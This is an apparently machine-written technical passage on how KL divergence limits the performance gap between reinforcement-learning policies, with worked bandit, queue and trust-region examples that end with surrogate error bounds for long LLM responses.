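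A variance proxy is never smaller than the variance, and it can be much larger. In the running example, the number of bad picks under the benchmark has variance 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. Using 9 as the variance proxy would give a bound of √(2 × 9 × 4.44) = 8.9, which is false because the true gap is 10. The quadratic must not fall below ψ at any λ, and the smallest variance proxy that satisfies this is about 18.2, since any smaller value fails at λ ≈ 4.4. The resulting bound is 12.7, the tightest available from the sub-Gaussian form here.

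Bernstein's approach uses the variance directly and adds a correction for large λ. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2023) proves the key lemma with the increasing function h(x) = (exp(x) − x − 1)/x². The lemma applies to any X with mean zero, variance v and upper bound b, even if X has no lower bound. For positive λ, exp(λX) = 1 + λX + λ²X²h(λX), which is at most 1 + λX + λ²X²h(λb) because h is increasing. Averaging removes the linear term and leaves 1 + λ²v h(λb), which is at most exp(λ²v h(λb)). The log moment-generating function is therefore at most λ²v h(λb).

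Expanding the exponential as a series shows that h(x) is at most 1/[2(1 − x/3)] for x between 0 and 3. With c = b/3, this gives

ψ(λ) ≤ vλ²/[2(1 − cλ)], for 0 < λ < 1/c.

A variable that satisfies this inequality is sub-gamma with variance factor v and scale c. For a sum of independent variables with the same upper limit, the variances add up and c stays the same. Inserting the inequality into the master inequality and setting the derivative to zero gives 1/λ = c + √(v/(2K)), and the bound becomes

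J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ √(2vK) + cK.

The linear term has little effect for small K and stays below the square-root term until K reaches 2v/c², which is 162 nats in the running example with c = 1/3. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* cites a theorem by Henry Lam on the worst mean of a quantity over all distributions within a small divergence δ of a given one. The mean shifts by √(2vδ) plus an error of order δ, so for small δ the variance determines the size of the shift, and the range does not appear in the leading term.

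For large K, the tails of the return distribution determine whether the linear term describes a real effect. If the return is bounded, the gap cannot exceed the range, so the linear term eventually overstates it. If extreme losses become rare only at an exponential rate, the worst gap grows in proportion to K. An example is the Laplace distribution, which Rigollet and Hütter use to illustrate tails heavier than Gaussian. In its standard form, the probability of a value further than t from zero is exp(−t), the variance is 2, and ψ(λ) is −log(1 − λ²) for 0 ≤ λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1. At K = 6.87, the tilted distribution has a mean shortfall of 9.5, compared with at most 5.2 for a normal distribution with the same variance.

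### The 100-round example with four levels of knowledge

In the running example, K is 4.44 and the regret gap is 10. The four calculations below keep K fixed and use increasingly detailed knowledge of the benchmark's regret, which equals its number of bad picks.

**Only the range.** Suppose that we know only that the regret over 100 rounds lies between 0 and 100. Hoeffding's lemma gives ψ(λ) ≤ λ² × 100²/8 = 1,250λ². The best λ is √(8 × 4.44)/100 = 0.0596, and the bound is

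4.44/0.0596 + 1,250 × 0.0596 = 74.5 + 74.5 = 149.

This bound is useless, since no policy can have a regret above 100. Even the range and the mean together place no useful limit on the gap at this divergence, so the problem does not come from Hoeffding's lemma. For example, a benchmark that picks the bad arm in all 100 rounds with probability 1/10, and otherwise never picks it, also has an expected regret of 10. A policy that always picks the bad arm has a divergence of only ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats from this benchmark, and its regret gap is 90.

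**Independent rounds.** Now suppose we also know that the benchmark chooses independently in each round. Each round contributes a regret between 0 and 1, with variance proxy 1/4, so the total has variance proxy 25. The best λ is √(2 × 4.44/25) = 0.596, and the bound is

4.44/0.596 + 0.596 × 25/2 = 7.45 + 7.45 = 14.9.

The standard deviation implied by the variance proxy has fallen from 50 to 5, and the bound has also fallen by a factor of ten.

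**The variance.** Each round has variance 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the total has variance 9. A single round's regret exceeds its mean by less than 1, which allows c = 1/3. The best λ satisfies 1/λ = 1/3 + √(9/(2 × 4.44)) = 1.340, so λ = 0.746. The bound is

√(2 × 9 × 4.44) + 4.44/3 = 8.94 + 1.48 = 10.4.

A bad pick actually exceeds the mean by 0.9, so c = 0.3 is also valid and lowers the bound to 10.3.

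This calculation still depends on independence. If we knew only that the total had variance 9 and a maximum of 90 above its mean, c would be 30 and the bound would be 142. The true gap could also be large. Suppose a benchmark's regret is 9.9 in 900 runs out of 901 and 100 in the remaining run, so that its mean is 10 and its variance is 9. Tilting this distribution until the divergence is 4.44 raises the probability of a regret of 100 to about 74 per cent, which gives a gap of about 66.

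**The exact distribution.** The benchmark's number of bad picks has a binomial distribution, whose exact ψ is 3.67 at the best λ of 0.811. As before, the bound is

(4.44 + 3.67)/0.811 = 10.0.

This is the true gap, because the learned policy is a tilted version of the benchmark.

The remaining difference between 14.9 and 10 comes from the second derivative of ψ, which equals the variance of the number of bad picks under the tilted benchmark. That variance is 9 at λ = 0 and reaches 16 at λ = 0.811, where the tilted benchmark picks the bad arm with probability 0.2. Hoeffding's lemma uses 25 for every λ, so at λ = 0.811 it bounds ψ by 8.22, while the true value is 3.67.

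The table shows the same calculations for two other learned policies from the earlier comparison. Both policies are also tilted versions of the benchmark, so the exact calculation gives their true gaps.

| Learned policy's probability of the bad arm | K | Range only | Independent rounds | Variance, c = 1/3 | Exact distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.054 | 16.4 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4.44 | 149 | 14.9 | 10.4 | 10 |
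| 0.5 | 51.08 | 505 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 40 |

Within each row K is the same, so all of the slack comes from the replacement for ψ. When a bound based on KL divergence is useless, a better description of the benchmark's returns may therefore help more than a better estimate of K. A few hundred recorded runs are usually enough to estimate a variance of 9, though too few to estimate ψ directly. But the runs cannot replace the knowledge that the rounds are independent and that each loses at most 1, because a few hundred runs of the benchmark with the rare regret of 100 would most likely not include that regret.

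### Exchanging the two policies

Exchanging the policies in the derivation gives a second bound, based on KL(ρ‖π). Mroueh combines the two for sub-Gaussian returns. Let σ_ρ² and σ_π² be the variance proxies of the return under each policy. Then

J(ρ) − J(π) ≤ √(2 min{σ_ρ² KL(π‖ρ), σ_π² KL(ρ‖π)}).

Both inequalities hold, so the smaller right-hand side is a valid bound. Each divergence must be paired with the variance proxy of the policy in its second position. If the return lies in a known range [a, b] under every policy, both variance proxies can be (b − a)²/4, and the smaller divergence then gives the smaller bound.

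In the example, KL(ρ‖π) is 3.67. The learned policy also chooses independently in each round, so its return has the same variance proxy, 25. The best λ is √(2 × 3.67/25) = 0.542, and the bound is √(2 × 25 × 3.67) = 13.5, slightly tighter than 14.9. If the learned policy's choices depended on earlier rounds, we could not assume this variance proxy and could rely only on the bound of 14.9.

The reverse divergence has to be paired with the learned policy's variance, which is 100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16. Using the benchmark's variance would give √(2 × 9 × 3.67) + 3.67/3 = 9.4, which is below the true gap. The relevant tail is now that of unusually good runs, and a good pick beats the learned policy's average by only 0.2, so c = 0.2/3. The bound is then √(2 × 16 × 3.67) + 3.67 × 0.2/3 = 11.1, which is worse than the 10.4 from the original direction. With the exact distributions, both directions give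 10, because each policy is a tilted version of the other and reversing the direction only swaps 4.44 and 3.67 in the numerator.

The reverse divergence is often easier to estimate because it is an average over histories that the benchmark produces. Given recorded runs of the benchmark and both policies' action probabilities, one can estimate it without running the learned policy. *TeamTR* (Xie, Liu et al., 2026), a method for fine-tuning teams of language models, uses this direction for that reason. Its basic inequality applies to any function with a known maximum absolute value, so it requires no separate information about the new policy's tails.

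The reverse direction can also help when K is infinite. In the earlier case of a benchmark that never picks the bad arm and a learned policy that picks it once in a million rounds, KL(ρ‖π) over 100 rounds is about 0.0001 nats. If the learned policy chooses independently in each round, a variance proxy of 25 limits the regret gap to √(2 × 25 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.07, compared with a true gap of 0.0001.

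## How the bound grows with the number of steps

The sub-Gaussian bound on the regret gap, √(2σ²K), depends on the number of steps n through both K and σ². K is a sum over steps, so it usually grows with n. The variance proxy σ² of the benchmark's return also grows, at a rate that depends on how strongly the rewards at different steps are correlated.

### Linear growth and faster growth

Suppose that every reward lies in an interval of width 1, and that the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the histories that π produces, is ε at every step. Then K = nε. If the benchmark's rewards are independent, their total has a variance proxy of at most n/4, and the bound is

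√(2 × n/4 × nε) = n√(ε/2).

The gap per step is then at most √(ε/2), the same as for a run of a single step. If we know only that each reward lies in its interval, the variance proxy of the total can be as large as n²/4, and the bound becomes

√(2 × n²/4 × nε) = n√(nε/2).

The bound grows as n to the power 3/2, but the gap can never exceed n. The bound reaches n when nε is 2, and beyond that point it is no longer informative. In the running example, where ε is 0.0444, this happens after about 45 rounds.

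The bound can be tightened slightly when the divergence is spread evenly over the run. The reward at step s depends only on the first s steps, which have a divergence of sε, so the two policies' mean rewards at that step differ by at most √(sε/2). Adding up these limits gives about two thirds of n√(nε/2), which still grows as n^(3/2).

### A benchmark that commits once

Some benchmarks do need the larger variance proxy. Consider one that flips a fair coin before the first of 100 rounds and then picks the good arm in every round or the bad arm in every round, depending on the result. The learned policy does the same with a biased coin, which selects the bad arm with probability 0.6. The policies differ only in the first round, so

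K = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201.

The benchmark has an expected regret of 50 and the learned policy 60, so the regret gap is 10. The range of the return is 100, so the square-root bound is 100 × √(0.0201/2) = 10.03. The bound is nearly tight because Hoeffding's lemma is most accurate when the two extreme values are equally likely. Assuming independent rounds and using a variance proxy of 25 would give a bound of 1.0, a tenth of the true gap.

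In the running example, where both policies choose independently in each round, a gap of 10 required a divergence of 4.44 nats, about 220 times as much. Part of this difference comes from the benchmark policy there picking the bad arm with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. To isolate the effect of dependence between rounds, we can keep the same coins but have both policies flip them again after every m rounds.

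| Rounds per coin flip (m) | K | Variance proxy of the return | Regret gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 25 | 10 | 10.03 |
| 10 | 0.201 | 250 | 10 | 10.03 |
| 100 | 0.0201 | 2,500 | 10 | 10.03 |

The n rounds contain n/m flips, each deciding m rewards, so the variance proxy is (n/m) × m²/4 = nm/4. K is proportional to n/m, so the product of K and the variance proxy doesn't depend on m, and neither does the bound. When rounds depend more strongly on each other, a smaller divergence can therefore produce the same performance gap.

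If the policies commit once for all n rounds, the gap grows as n/10 while K stays at 0.0201. With independent rounds and K held fixed, the gap could grow only as √n.

The commitment in this example comes from the policy's memory of its first choice, but the environment can also cause it. If a policy can break the machine it controls in the first hour, one action decides the whole week's output, even if the policy depends only on the machine's current state.

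### Why the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does not settle the matter

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's result to sums of dependent quantities. Suppose that each term Dₜ in the sum D₁ + … + Dₙ, given everything before it, has mean zero and lies in an interval of width cₜ. Hoeffding's lemma then applies to each term in turn, and the sum has a variance proxy of (c₁² + … + cₙ²)/4.

A benchmark's return need not have a variance proxy of n/4, even though each reward lies in an interval of width 1. A reward's mean can depend on the history, so the inequality applies only to the sum of the deviations from these conditional means, rₜ − E[rₜ | hₜ]. For the benchmark that commits once, the deviation is +½ or −½ in the first round and 0 afterwards, because the first pick determines every later reward. The return still lies 50 above or 50 below its mean, and almost all of that variation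 is in the conditional means, which have been subtracted.

A correct use of the inequality takes Dₜ to be the change in the benchmark's expected return when the outcome of step t becomes known:

Dₜ = E_ρ[G | hₜ₊₁] − E_ρ[G | hₜ].

These changes add up to G − J(ρ), the deviation of the return from its mean. The change at step t includes the reward at that step and the step's effect on expected later rewards. (Trust-region bounds built from per-step advantages use a similar quantity.) For the benchmark that commits once, c₁ is 100 and every other width is zero, so the variance proxy is 100²/4 = 2,500. For independent rounds, every width is 1 and the variance proxy is 25.

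If no step can move the benchmark's expected return within an interval wider than B, the variance proxy is at most nB²/4. With a constant per-step KL of ε, the bound on the regret gap is then

nB√(ε/2).

This is linear in n as long as B does not grow with n. Bounded influence thus replaces the extra factor of √n with the constant B.

Another sufficient condition is that the variables, though dependent, lie between 0 and 1 and each have the same mean p whatever the earlier values were. Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues (2011) prove in *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* that the expected value of any convex function of such a sequence is at most what it would be for independent variables that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The exponential of λ times the sum is convex, so ψ is at most its value for a binomial count.

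Suppose that a benchmark switches between two arms in response to its past rewards. One arm always has a loss of 0.1, and the other has a loss of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The rounds are dependent, but the expected loss in the next round is always 0.1. For K = 4.44 over 100 rounds, the exact binomial calculation therefore still bounds the gap by 10. The benchmark that commits once fails this condition, because its expected loss in the second round is 0 or 1 depending on the first pick.

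Bandit algorithms let past rewards influence which arm they pick, so the observed rewards usually fail the condition too. Seldin and colleagues reweight the rewards so that the condition holds. In each round, they divide the chosen arm's reward by the probability of picking that arm, and record zero for every other arm. The expected value of an arm's reweighted reward is then the arm's true mean, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Reweighting also widens the range of the rewards, because dividing by a small probability can produce very large values. Their regret bound for a bandit learner grows roughly as n to the power 3/4, which they acknowledge is looser than the best known bounds.

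### What mixing buys

A process mixes if it gradually forgets its past, so that rewards far apart in time are nearly uncorrelated. Dupuis and colleagues express the benefit through the variance of a sum. For a benchmark in a steady state (one whose statistics do not change over time), let A(k) be the covariance between two rewards k steps apart. The variance of the return, divided by n, approaches

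τ = A(0) + 2[A(1) + A(2) + …],

provided the sum of the absolute covariances is finite. They call τ the integrated autocorrelation function. For small ε the largest possible gap per step is about √(2τε), which does not depend on n. If the rewards are independent, only A(0) remains.

A sticky version of the coin-flipping benchmark lies between the two extremes. It chooses its first arm with a fair coin, and in each later round it repeats its previous choice with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The covariance between picks k rounds apart is 0.25 × 0.8ᵏ, so τ = 0.25 + 2 = 2.25, nine times the value for independent flips.

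Suppose the learned policy switches from the good arm to the bad one with probability 0.12 and back with probability 0.08. In the long run it picks the bad arm in 60 per cent of rounds, compared with 50 per cent for the benchmark, so the gap is 0.1 per round. The per-round divergence is 0.0021 after a good pick and 0.0024 after a bad one, or 0.00226 on average. Two policies that choose independently each round, picking the bad arm with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, have the same gap but a divergence of 0.0201 per round, about nine times as much. For the sticky policies, the estimate √(2τε) gives 0.101 per round, close to the true gap of 0.1.

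Only the benchmark has to mix, since the learned policy's memory affects the bound only through K.

### Time averages and the relative entropy rate

The same scaling problem arises in uncertainty quantification, the study of how errors in a model affect its predictions. Researchers in this field compare a tractable baseline model, which corresponds to ρ, with a more accurate but less tractable alternative, which corresponds to π. *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (Katsoulakis, Rey-Bellet and Wang, 2016) shows that Pinsker-type bounds fail when a system has many particles or runs for a long time. The range of an average over n particles or steps stays constant as n grows, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to n, so the bound grows as √n. Other classical inequalities either also grow without limit or stop distinguishing good approximations from bad ones.

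The bound based on ψ doesn't have this defect for averages whose variance shrinks as 1/n, because the variance shrinks as K grows and the two effects cancel. Katsoulakis and colleagues tested the bound on the magnetisation of Ising models, which are simple mathematical models of magnets. The bounds stayed tight even when the parameters of the two models differed by 50 per cent or more.

For long runs, K is less useful than its growth per step. Dupuis and colleagues use the relative entropy rate, the limit of K/n as n goes to infinity. If both processes are Markov chains and the alternative starts in its steady state, K equals n times this rate plus a fixed term for the difference between the starting distributions. For two policies that depend only on the current state of a Markov decision process, the environment's probabilities cancel as before, and the rate is the KL divergence between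 the policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states the learned policy visits in the long run. For the sticky policies, the rate is 0.00226.

Dividing the master inequality by n and letting n go to infinity gives the bound of Dupuis and colleagues for long-run averages. Let η be the relative entropy rate and let ψ̄(λ) be the limit of ψ(λ)/n. The long-run gap per step is at most

[η + ψ̄(λ)] / λ, for every λ > 0.

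The main assumption is that the limit ψ̄(λ) exists and is finite for λ near zero. For a benchmark with finitely many states, ψ̄(λ) is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Each entry of this matrix is a transition probability multiplied by the exponential of λ times the centred loss in the next state. For the sticky benchmark and η = 0.00226, the best λ gives a bound of 0.1004 per round.

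The benchmark that commits once shows that the assumption about ψ̄ does not guarantee a useful bound. Its K stays fixed as n grows, so η is zero, yet the gap per round remains 0.1. The limit ψ̄(λ) exists and equals λ/2 for positive λ, so the bound is 0.5 per round, the largest gap any policy could have against this benchmark.

Eigenvalues are hard to compute when there are many states. Birrell and Rey-Bellet replace them with a Poincaré inequality, which describes how quickly a process forgets. In discrete time it requires that, in the benchmark's steady state, the variance of any function of the state is at most α times half the mean squared change of that function in one step. A small α means that no function of the state can vary widely while changing slowly. If v is the variance of the reward in the steady state and M is the furthest the loss can rise above its mean, the long-run gap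 per step satisfies

gap ≤ √(4αvη) + αMη.

This is the sub-gamma bound with variance factor 2αv and scale αM. For the sticky benchmark, α is 5, v is 0.25 and M is 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.112. One pick can change the expected number of bad picks by at most 5, and using this bounded influence alone gives a bound of 0.168. The benchmark that commits once has no finite α.

The discrete-time version assumes that both processes are Markov chains in their steady states, with a finite KL divergence between those states. In one of Birrell and Rey-Bellet's examples, the state is a string of d binary values, and each step redraws one value chosen at random. Here α = d, so the bound is weaker for longer strings, which take longer to refresh. They also warn that the method often works poorly, and is sometimes useless, for processes that look different when run backwards in time, such as those that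 move steadily around a loop.

### A queue with memory

One worked case of Birrell and Rey-Bellet involves a quantity with no upper limit. Customers arrive at random, and there are infinitely many servers, so service begins at once. In the baseline model, both the gaps between arrivals and the service times follow exponential distributions, which have no memory. The quantity of interest is the average number of customers present. If customers arrive at rate a, each is served at rate s, and the alternative model has relative entropy rate η, the long-run average can exceed the baseline's by at most

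[2√(aη) + η] / s.

The result requires a finite η, but the alternative need not be a Markov process. The baseline's ψ̄(λ) has exactly the sub-gamma form for this quantity, so using that form does not make the formula any looser.

Suppose that 10 customers arrive per hour and each stays for an hour on average, so the baseline averages 10 customers present. An alternative with η = 0.1 nats per hour can average at most 12.1. It reaches this limit if arrivals are 10 per cent more frequent and stays are 10 per cent longer, since η is then exactly 0.1 and the average is 11 × 1.1 = 12.1. If only the arrival rate changes, the bound is less accurate. Dupuis and colleagues calculated that, for the same process, it is √2 times the true effect when the change is small.

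In the paper's application, the time between successive arrivals or departures no longer has an exponential distribution. Suppose each time becomes the sum of two independent exponential times, with the mean unchanged. This adds 0.116 nats of KL divergence per event. With about 20 events per hour, η is 2.32 and the bound allows almost 12 extra customers. But the long-run average depends only on the mean times between events, which have not changed, so the true difference is zero.

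### Discounted rewards

Time averages avoid the infinite K of an endless run by dividing by n. Another common choice is to discount, multiplying the reward at step s by γˢ⁻¹ for some discount factor γ below 1. Birrell and colleagues bound discounted quantities by applying the inequality separately at each time, using only the divergence accumulated up to that time, and taking the discounted average. Late disagreements between the policies add little to this bound because they affect only heavily discounted rewards.

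In discrete time, with rewards in an interval of width 1 and a constant per-step KL of ε, the gap in the reward at step s is at most √(sε/2). The discount weights, normalised to sum to one, have an average step of H = 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon. Since the square root is concave, the total discounted gap is at most

H√(Hε/2).

This is the range-only bound with n replaced by the effective horizon H, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Discounting makes the bound finite over an infinite run, but in this form the bound still grows as H^(3/2).

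### When the gap grows more slowly than n

A learning algorithm is usually judged by whether its cumulative regret grows more slowly than n, since its average regret per step then goes to zero. The learned policy's regret is the benchmark's regret plus the regret gap, so it grows more slowly than n if both of these terms do.

With a variance proxy of n/4, the bound is √(nK/2). It grows more slowly than n exactly when K does, that is, when the average per-step KL goes to zero. The faster this average falls, the more slowly the bound grows. The table uses a KL of 0.02 in the first step and assumes that the variance proxy stays at n/4.

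| Per-step KL at step t | Growth of K | Growth of the bound | Bound at n = 100 | Bound at n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | n | n | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.02/√t | √n | n to the power 3/4 | 4.3 | 141 |
| 0.02/t | log n | √(n log n) | 2.3 | 31 |
| 0.02/t² | bounded | √n | 1.3 | 13 |

More generally, if the per-step KL falls as t to the power −a, with a between 0 and 1, the bound grows as n to the power 1 − a/2. Independent coin flips show that these powers are correct. Raising the probability of a bad pick from 0.5 to 0.5 + δ gives a KL of about 2δ² nats, so a KL of εₜ in round t allows an increase of about √(εₜ/2). The sum of these increases over n rounds grows with the same power of n as the bound.

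The gap can also stay small without a shrinking per-step KL, if the policies differ only in ways that never affect the reward.

If we know only the range of the return, the bound is n√(K/2), which grows more slowly than n only if the total K goes to zero. K never decreases as a run gets longer, so for a fixed pair of policies it can't go to zero unless they behave identically. In the last row of the table, K stays below 0.033, yet the range-only bound at 10,000 steps is about 1,280, a hundred times the value shown.

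The bounded-influence case again falls in between. If one step can move the benchmark's expected return only within an interval of width at most B, the bound is B√(nK/2), and K has to grow more slowly than n/B². The size of B matters when the benchmark is itself a learning algorithm, as it is for policies that approximate Thompson sampling. A few unlucky early rewards can make such a benchmark avoid the best arm for a long time, so B may grow with n. The per-step KL then has to fall faster than the table shows.

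## Trust regions: bounding the effect of one policy update

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small updates. Before each update, the current policy produces a batch of runs, which the training algorithm uses to choose a slightly different policy. The benchmark ρ is now the policy that produced the runs, and π is the policy after the update. The bounds so far limit how much one update can lower the expected return, but they can't show whether the update raises or lowers it. Trust-region methods estimate the gain from the runs of ρ and keep π inside a region around ρ where the estimate is reliable.

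### The performance difference lemma

The estimate uses an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. Let V(h) be the expected return, including past rewards, of a run that begins with history h and then follows ρ. Let Q(h, a) be the same expectation when the run takes action a after h and then follows ρ. The advantage A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h) is the change in expected return when the next action is a instead of one drawn from ρ.

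As in the Azuma–Hoeffding argument, the changes in V along any trajectory add up to the deviation of the return from its mean:

G(τ) − J(ρ) = Σₜ [V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)].

Now average over trajectories from π. Given the history and the action, the next percept comes from the environment, which is the same for both policies, so the mean of V(hₜ₊₁) is Q(hₜ, aₜ). Each term becomes an advantage, and the result is the performance difference lemma:

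J(π) − J(ρ) = E_π[ Σₜ A(hₜ, aₜ) ].

The sum adds up ρ's advantages at each step of a run generated by π, the same run whose return appears on the left. If we averaged over runs of ρ instead, the sum would be zero, because the mean advantage of ρ's own actions is zero at every history.

In the running example, a bad pick has an advantage of −0.9 and a good pick +0.1, whatever happened before. The learned policy's mean advantage is 0.2 × (−0.9) + 0.8 × 0.1 = −0.1 per round, or −10 over 100 rounds.

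### The surrogate objective and its error

Before the update there are no runs of π to average over. The surrogate objective keeps π's action probabilities but takes the histories from ρ:

L(π) = E_ρ[ Σₜ g(hₜ) ], where g(h) = Σₐ π(a | h) A(h, a).

An algorithm can estimate L from recorded runs of ρ by multiplying the advantage of each recorded action by the ratio π(a | h)/ρ(a | h). The surrogate error is the part of the true change that L misses:

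J(π) − J(ρ) − L(π) = Σₜ { E_π[g(hₜ)] − E_ρ[g(hₜ)] }.

Suppose a policy decides whether to switch off each of two backup pumps, one after the other. Switching off only one pump saves 1 unit of cost, and switching off both causes a flood, for a net loss of 10. The benchmark policy leaves both on, and the new policy switches each one off with probability p. In the benchmark's runs the other pump is always on, so each switch-off has an advantage of +1 and the surrogate is 2p. The true change is 2p − 12p². For p = 0.05, the surrogate is 0.10 and the true change is 0.07. For p = 0.5, the surrogate is 1 but the true change is −2.

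The error here is −12p², which is small for small p because it arises only when the new policy differs from the old one twice, once to reach an unfamiliar history and once to act differently there. In general, the surrogate and the true change have the same gradient at π = ρ, so they match to first order (*Align and Filter*, 2026). In the running example, the advantages don't depend on the history, so the error is zero however far apart the policies are.

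Weighting each whole return by the product of the ratios along its trajectory would remove the error. However, if each ratio varied independently with a variance of 0.01, the product over 4,096 steps would have a variance of about 5 × 10¹⁷. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that for a broad class of updates without a KL penalty, the best policy is a stationary point only if the weights take this product form. The surrogate avoids this variance but introduces an error, so its users need to know how large the error can be.

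### Error bounds from 2002 to 2017

Most authors state these bounds for Markov decision processes with rewards discounted by a factor γ. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, follows a candidate policy with a small probability α at each step and ρ otherwise. The surrogate error is then at most

2γ g_max α² / (1 − γ)²,

where g_max is the candidate's largest absolute mean advantage in any state. The factor α² arises because an error at a given step requires the new policy to follow the candidate at that step and to have followed it at least once before.

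*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), usually abbreviated to TRPO, extends the bound to any pair of policies. Here α is the largest total variation distance between their action probabilities in any state. The proof draws the two policies' actions jointly, so that they agree with probability at least 1 − α at every step. If A_max is the largest absolute advantage, the error is at most

4γ A_max α² / (1 − γ)²,

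in the form that *Muesli* (2021) gives. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most 2γ A_max δ/(1 − γ)² when the KL divergence between the action probabilities is at most δ in every state.

The bound guarantees that an update helps only if the surrogate exceeds the error bound. The divergence δ limits both the error and the surrogate, which is at most A_max √(2δ)/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, A_max = 1 and δ = 0.001, the surrogate can reach 4.5, while the error bound is 19.8. With these values of γ and A_max, the surrogate can exceed the error bound only when δ is below about 0.00005, and updates that small would make training very slow. The TRPO algorithm therefore uses the bound only as motivation. It maximises L while keeping the reverse divergence KL(ρ‖π), averaged over the states ρ visits, below a chosen limit.

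Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017 for training under safety constraints, has a bound that suits an average better:

2γ g_max E_ρ[TV] / (1 − γ)².

E_ρ[TV] is the total variation distance between the action probabilities, averaged over the states ρ visits, and g_max now refers to π. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) credits this bound to a series of papers that runs from Kakade and Langford to CPO. The bound is never larger than the TRPO bound, because g_max is at most 2αA_max and the average distance is at most α.

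*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) uses such a bound to limit how much one TRPO update can reduce the expected return. The current policy satisfies the constraint and has a surrogate L of zero, so the chosen policy has a surrogate of at least zero. The expected return can therefore fall by at most √(2δ) γ g_max/(1 − γ)², where δ is now the limit on the average divergence. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this is 1,400 g_max, while discounted returns from rewards between 0 and 1 lie between 0 and 100.

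The remaining obstacle is g_max, which is a maximum over all states, including those that ρ never visits. *Align and Filter* calls it challenging to evaluate. *Value Enhancement of Reinforcement Learning via Efficient and Robust Trust Region Optimization* (2023) replaces it with a constant and bounds the error by a multiple of the squared average distance. This bound requires every state to have a starting probability above some fixed minimum. Text generation doesn't meet that condition because every response starts at a prompt.

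### What PPO's clipping guarantees

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also from 2017, has no explicit constraint. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) describes it as an approximation to TRPO that needs less computation. For each recorded action with ratio r and advantage A, PPO's objective takes the smaller of rA and the same product with r clipped to an interval such as [0.8, 1.2]. With this interval, once an update has raised the probability of an advantageous action by 20 per cent, or lowered that of a disadvantageous action by 20 per cent, moving it further in the same direction adds nothing to the objective, so that action's gradient is zero.

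Clipping removes an incentive to move further, but it doesn't bound how far the policy moves. All actions share the same parameters, so gradients from other recorded actions can push an action's probability ratio past the clipping limit, and the clipped term's zero gradient does not pull it back.

The ratio of one recorded action is also a poor measure of divergence. If an action's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and clipping has no effect, although KL(ρ‖π) at that history is at least 0.18 nats. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the ratio of 2 is far outside the clipping interval, although the divergence can be as small as 0.0003 nats. PPO therefore has no guarantee like TRPO's. Newer methods replace the ratio test with a measure that compares the two policies' probabilities for all actions.

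### When the sampling policy is not the training policy

Language models have made the choice of benchmark less obvious. A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The history is the prompt and the tokens so far, and a reward, here between 0 and 1, arrives at the end. Most training systems generate responses with one program and compute updates with another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe three reasons why the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token:

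- The programs add numbers in different orders and at different precisions, so their rounding errors differ.
- Some models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones they use.
- In systems that generate and train at the same time, the generating program works with slightly older parameters.

ρ has to be the policy of the program that generated the surrogate's histories. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this choice. Many open-source systems instead recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training program and measure the trust region from those probabilities. When an otherwise stable method was changed to do this, the mismatch between the two programs grew and performance collapsed. Training without a trust region also collapsed, even at very small learning rates.

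Mismatch also exposes a gap in PPO's clipping. If the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. For a negative advantage, the smaller of PPO's two products is the unclipped one, so numerical noise produces an enormous gradient. (Li and colleagues present this case with the two probabilities exchanged, which would make the ratio about 0.001.)

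### Error bounds for responses of 4,096 tokens

Li and colleagues bound the surrogate error for a response of n tokens without discounting. Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions at any history, and let δ be the largest KL(ρ‖π) between them. The mean advantage g is then at most 2α in absolute value. The error at token t is at most 4α times the history shift, which is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions of histories before that token. Summing over tokens bounds the total error, and the size of this bound depends on how one limits the shift.

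The classical argument adds the per-token distances, which limits the shift to (t − 1)α. The sum is 2n(n − 1)α², which is at most n(n − 1)δ by Pinsker's inequality. With n = 4,096 and δ = 0.0001, the error bound is 1,677, although the reward lies between 0 and 1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so capping the shift at 1 already reduces the bound to 114.

The bound improves further if we add the KL divergences first and then apply Pinsker's inequality. The divergence between the history distributions is at most (t − 1)δ by the chain rule, so the shift is at most √((t − 1)δ/2). The sum is then about (4/3)n^(3/2)δ, or 35.

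The "mixed" bounds use the total variation distance D between the distributions of whole responses to limit the distance between history distributions at every token. This limit holds because each history is part of a response. By Pinsker's inequality, D is at most √(KL(ρ‖π)/2), where KL(ρ‖π) is the divergence over whole responses, so the error bound becomes 2n√(δ KL(ρ‖π)). For a whole-response divergence of 0.01, this is 8.2. Li and colleagues also consider total variation distances below the limits from Pinsker's inequality, α = 0.005 and D = 0.05, which reduce the bound 4nαD to 4.1.

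| Bound | Limit on the shift before token t | Growth with n | From KL alone | With α = 0.005, D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | (t − 1)α | n² | 1,677 | 839 |
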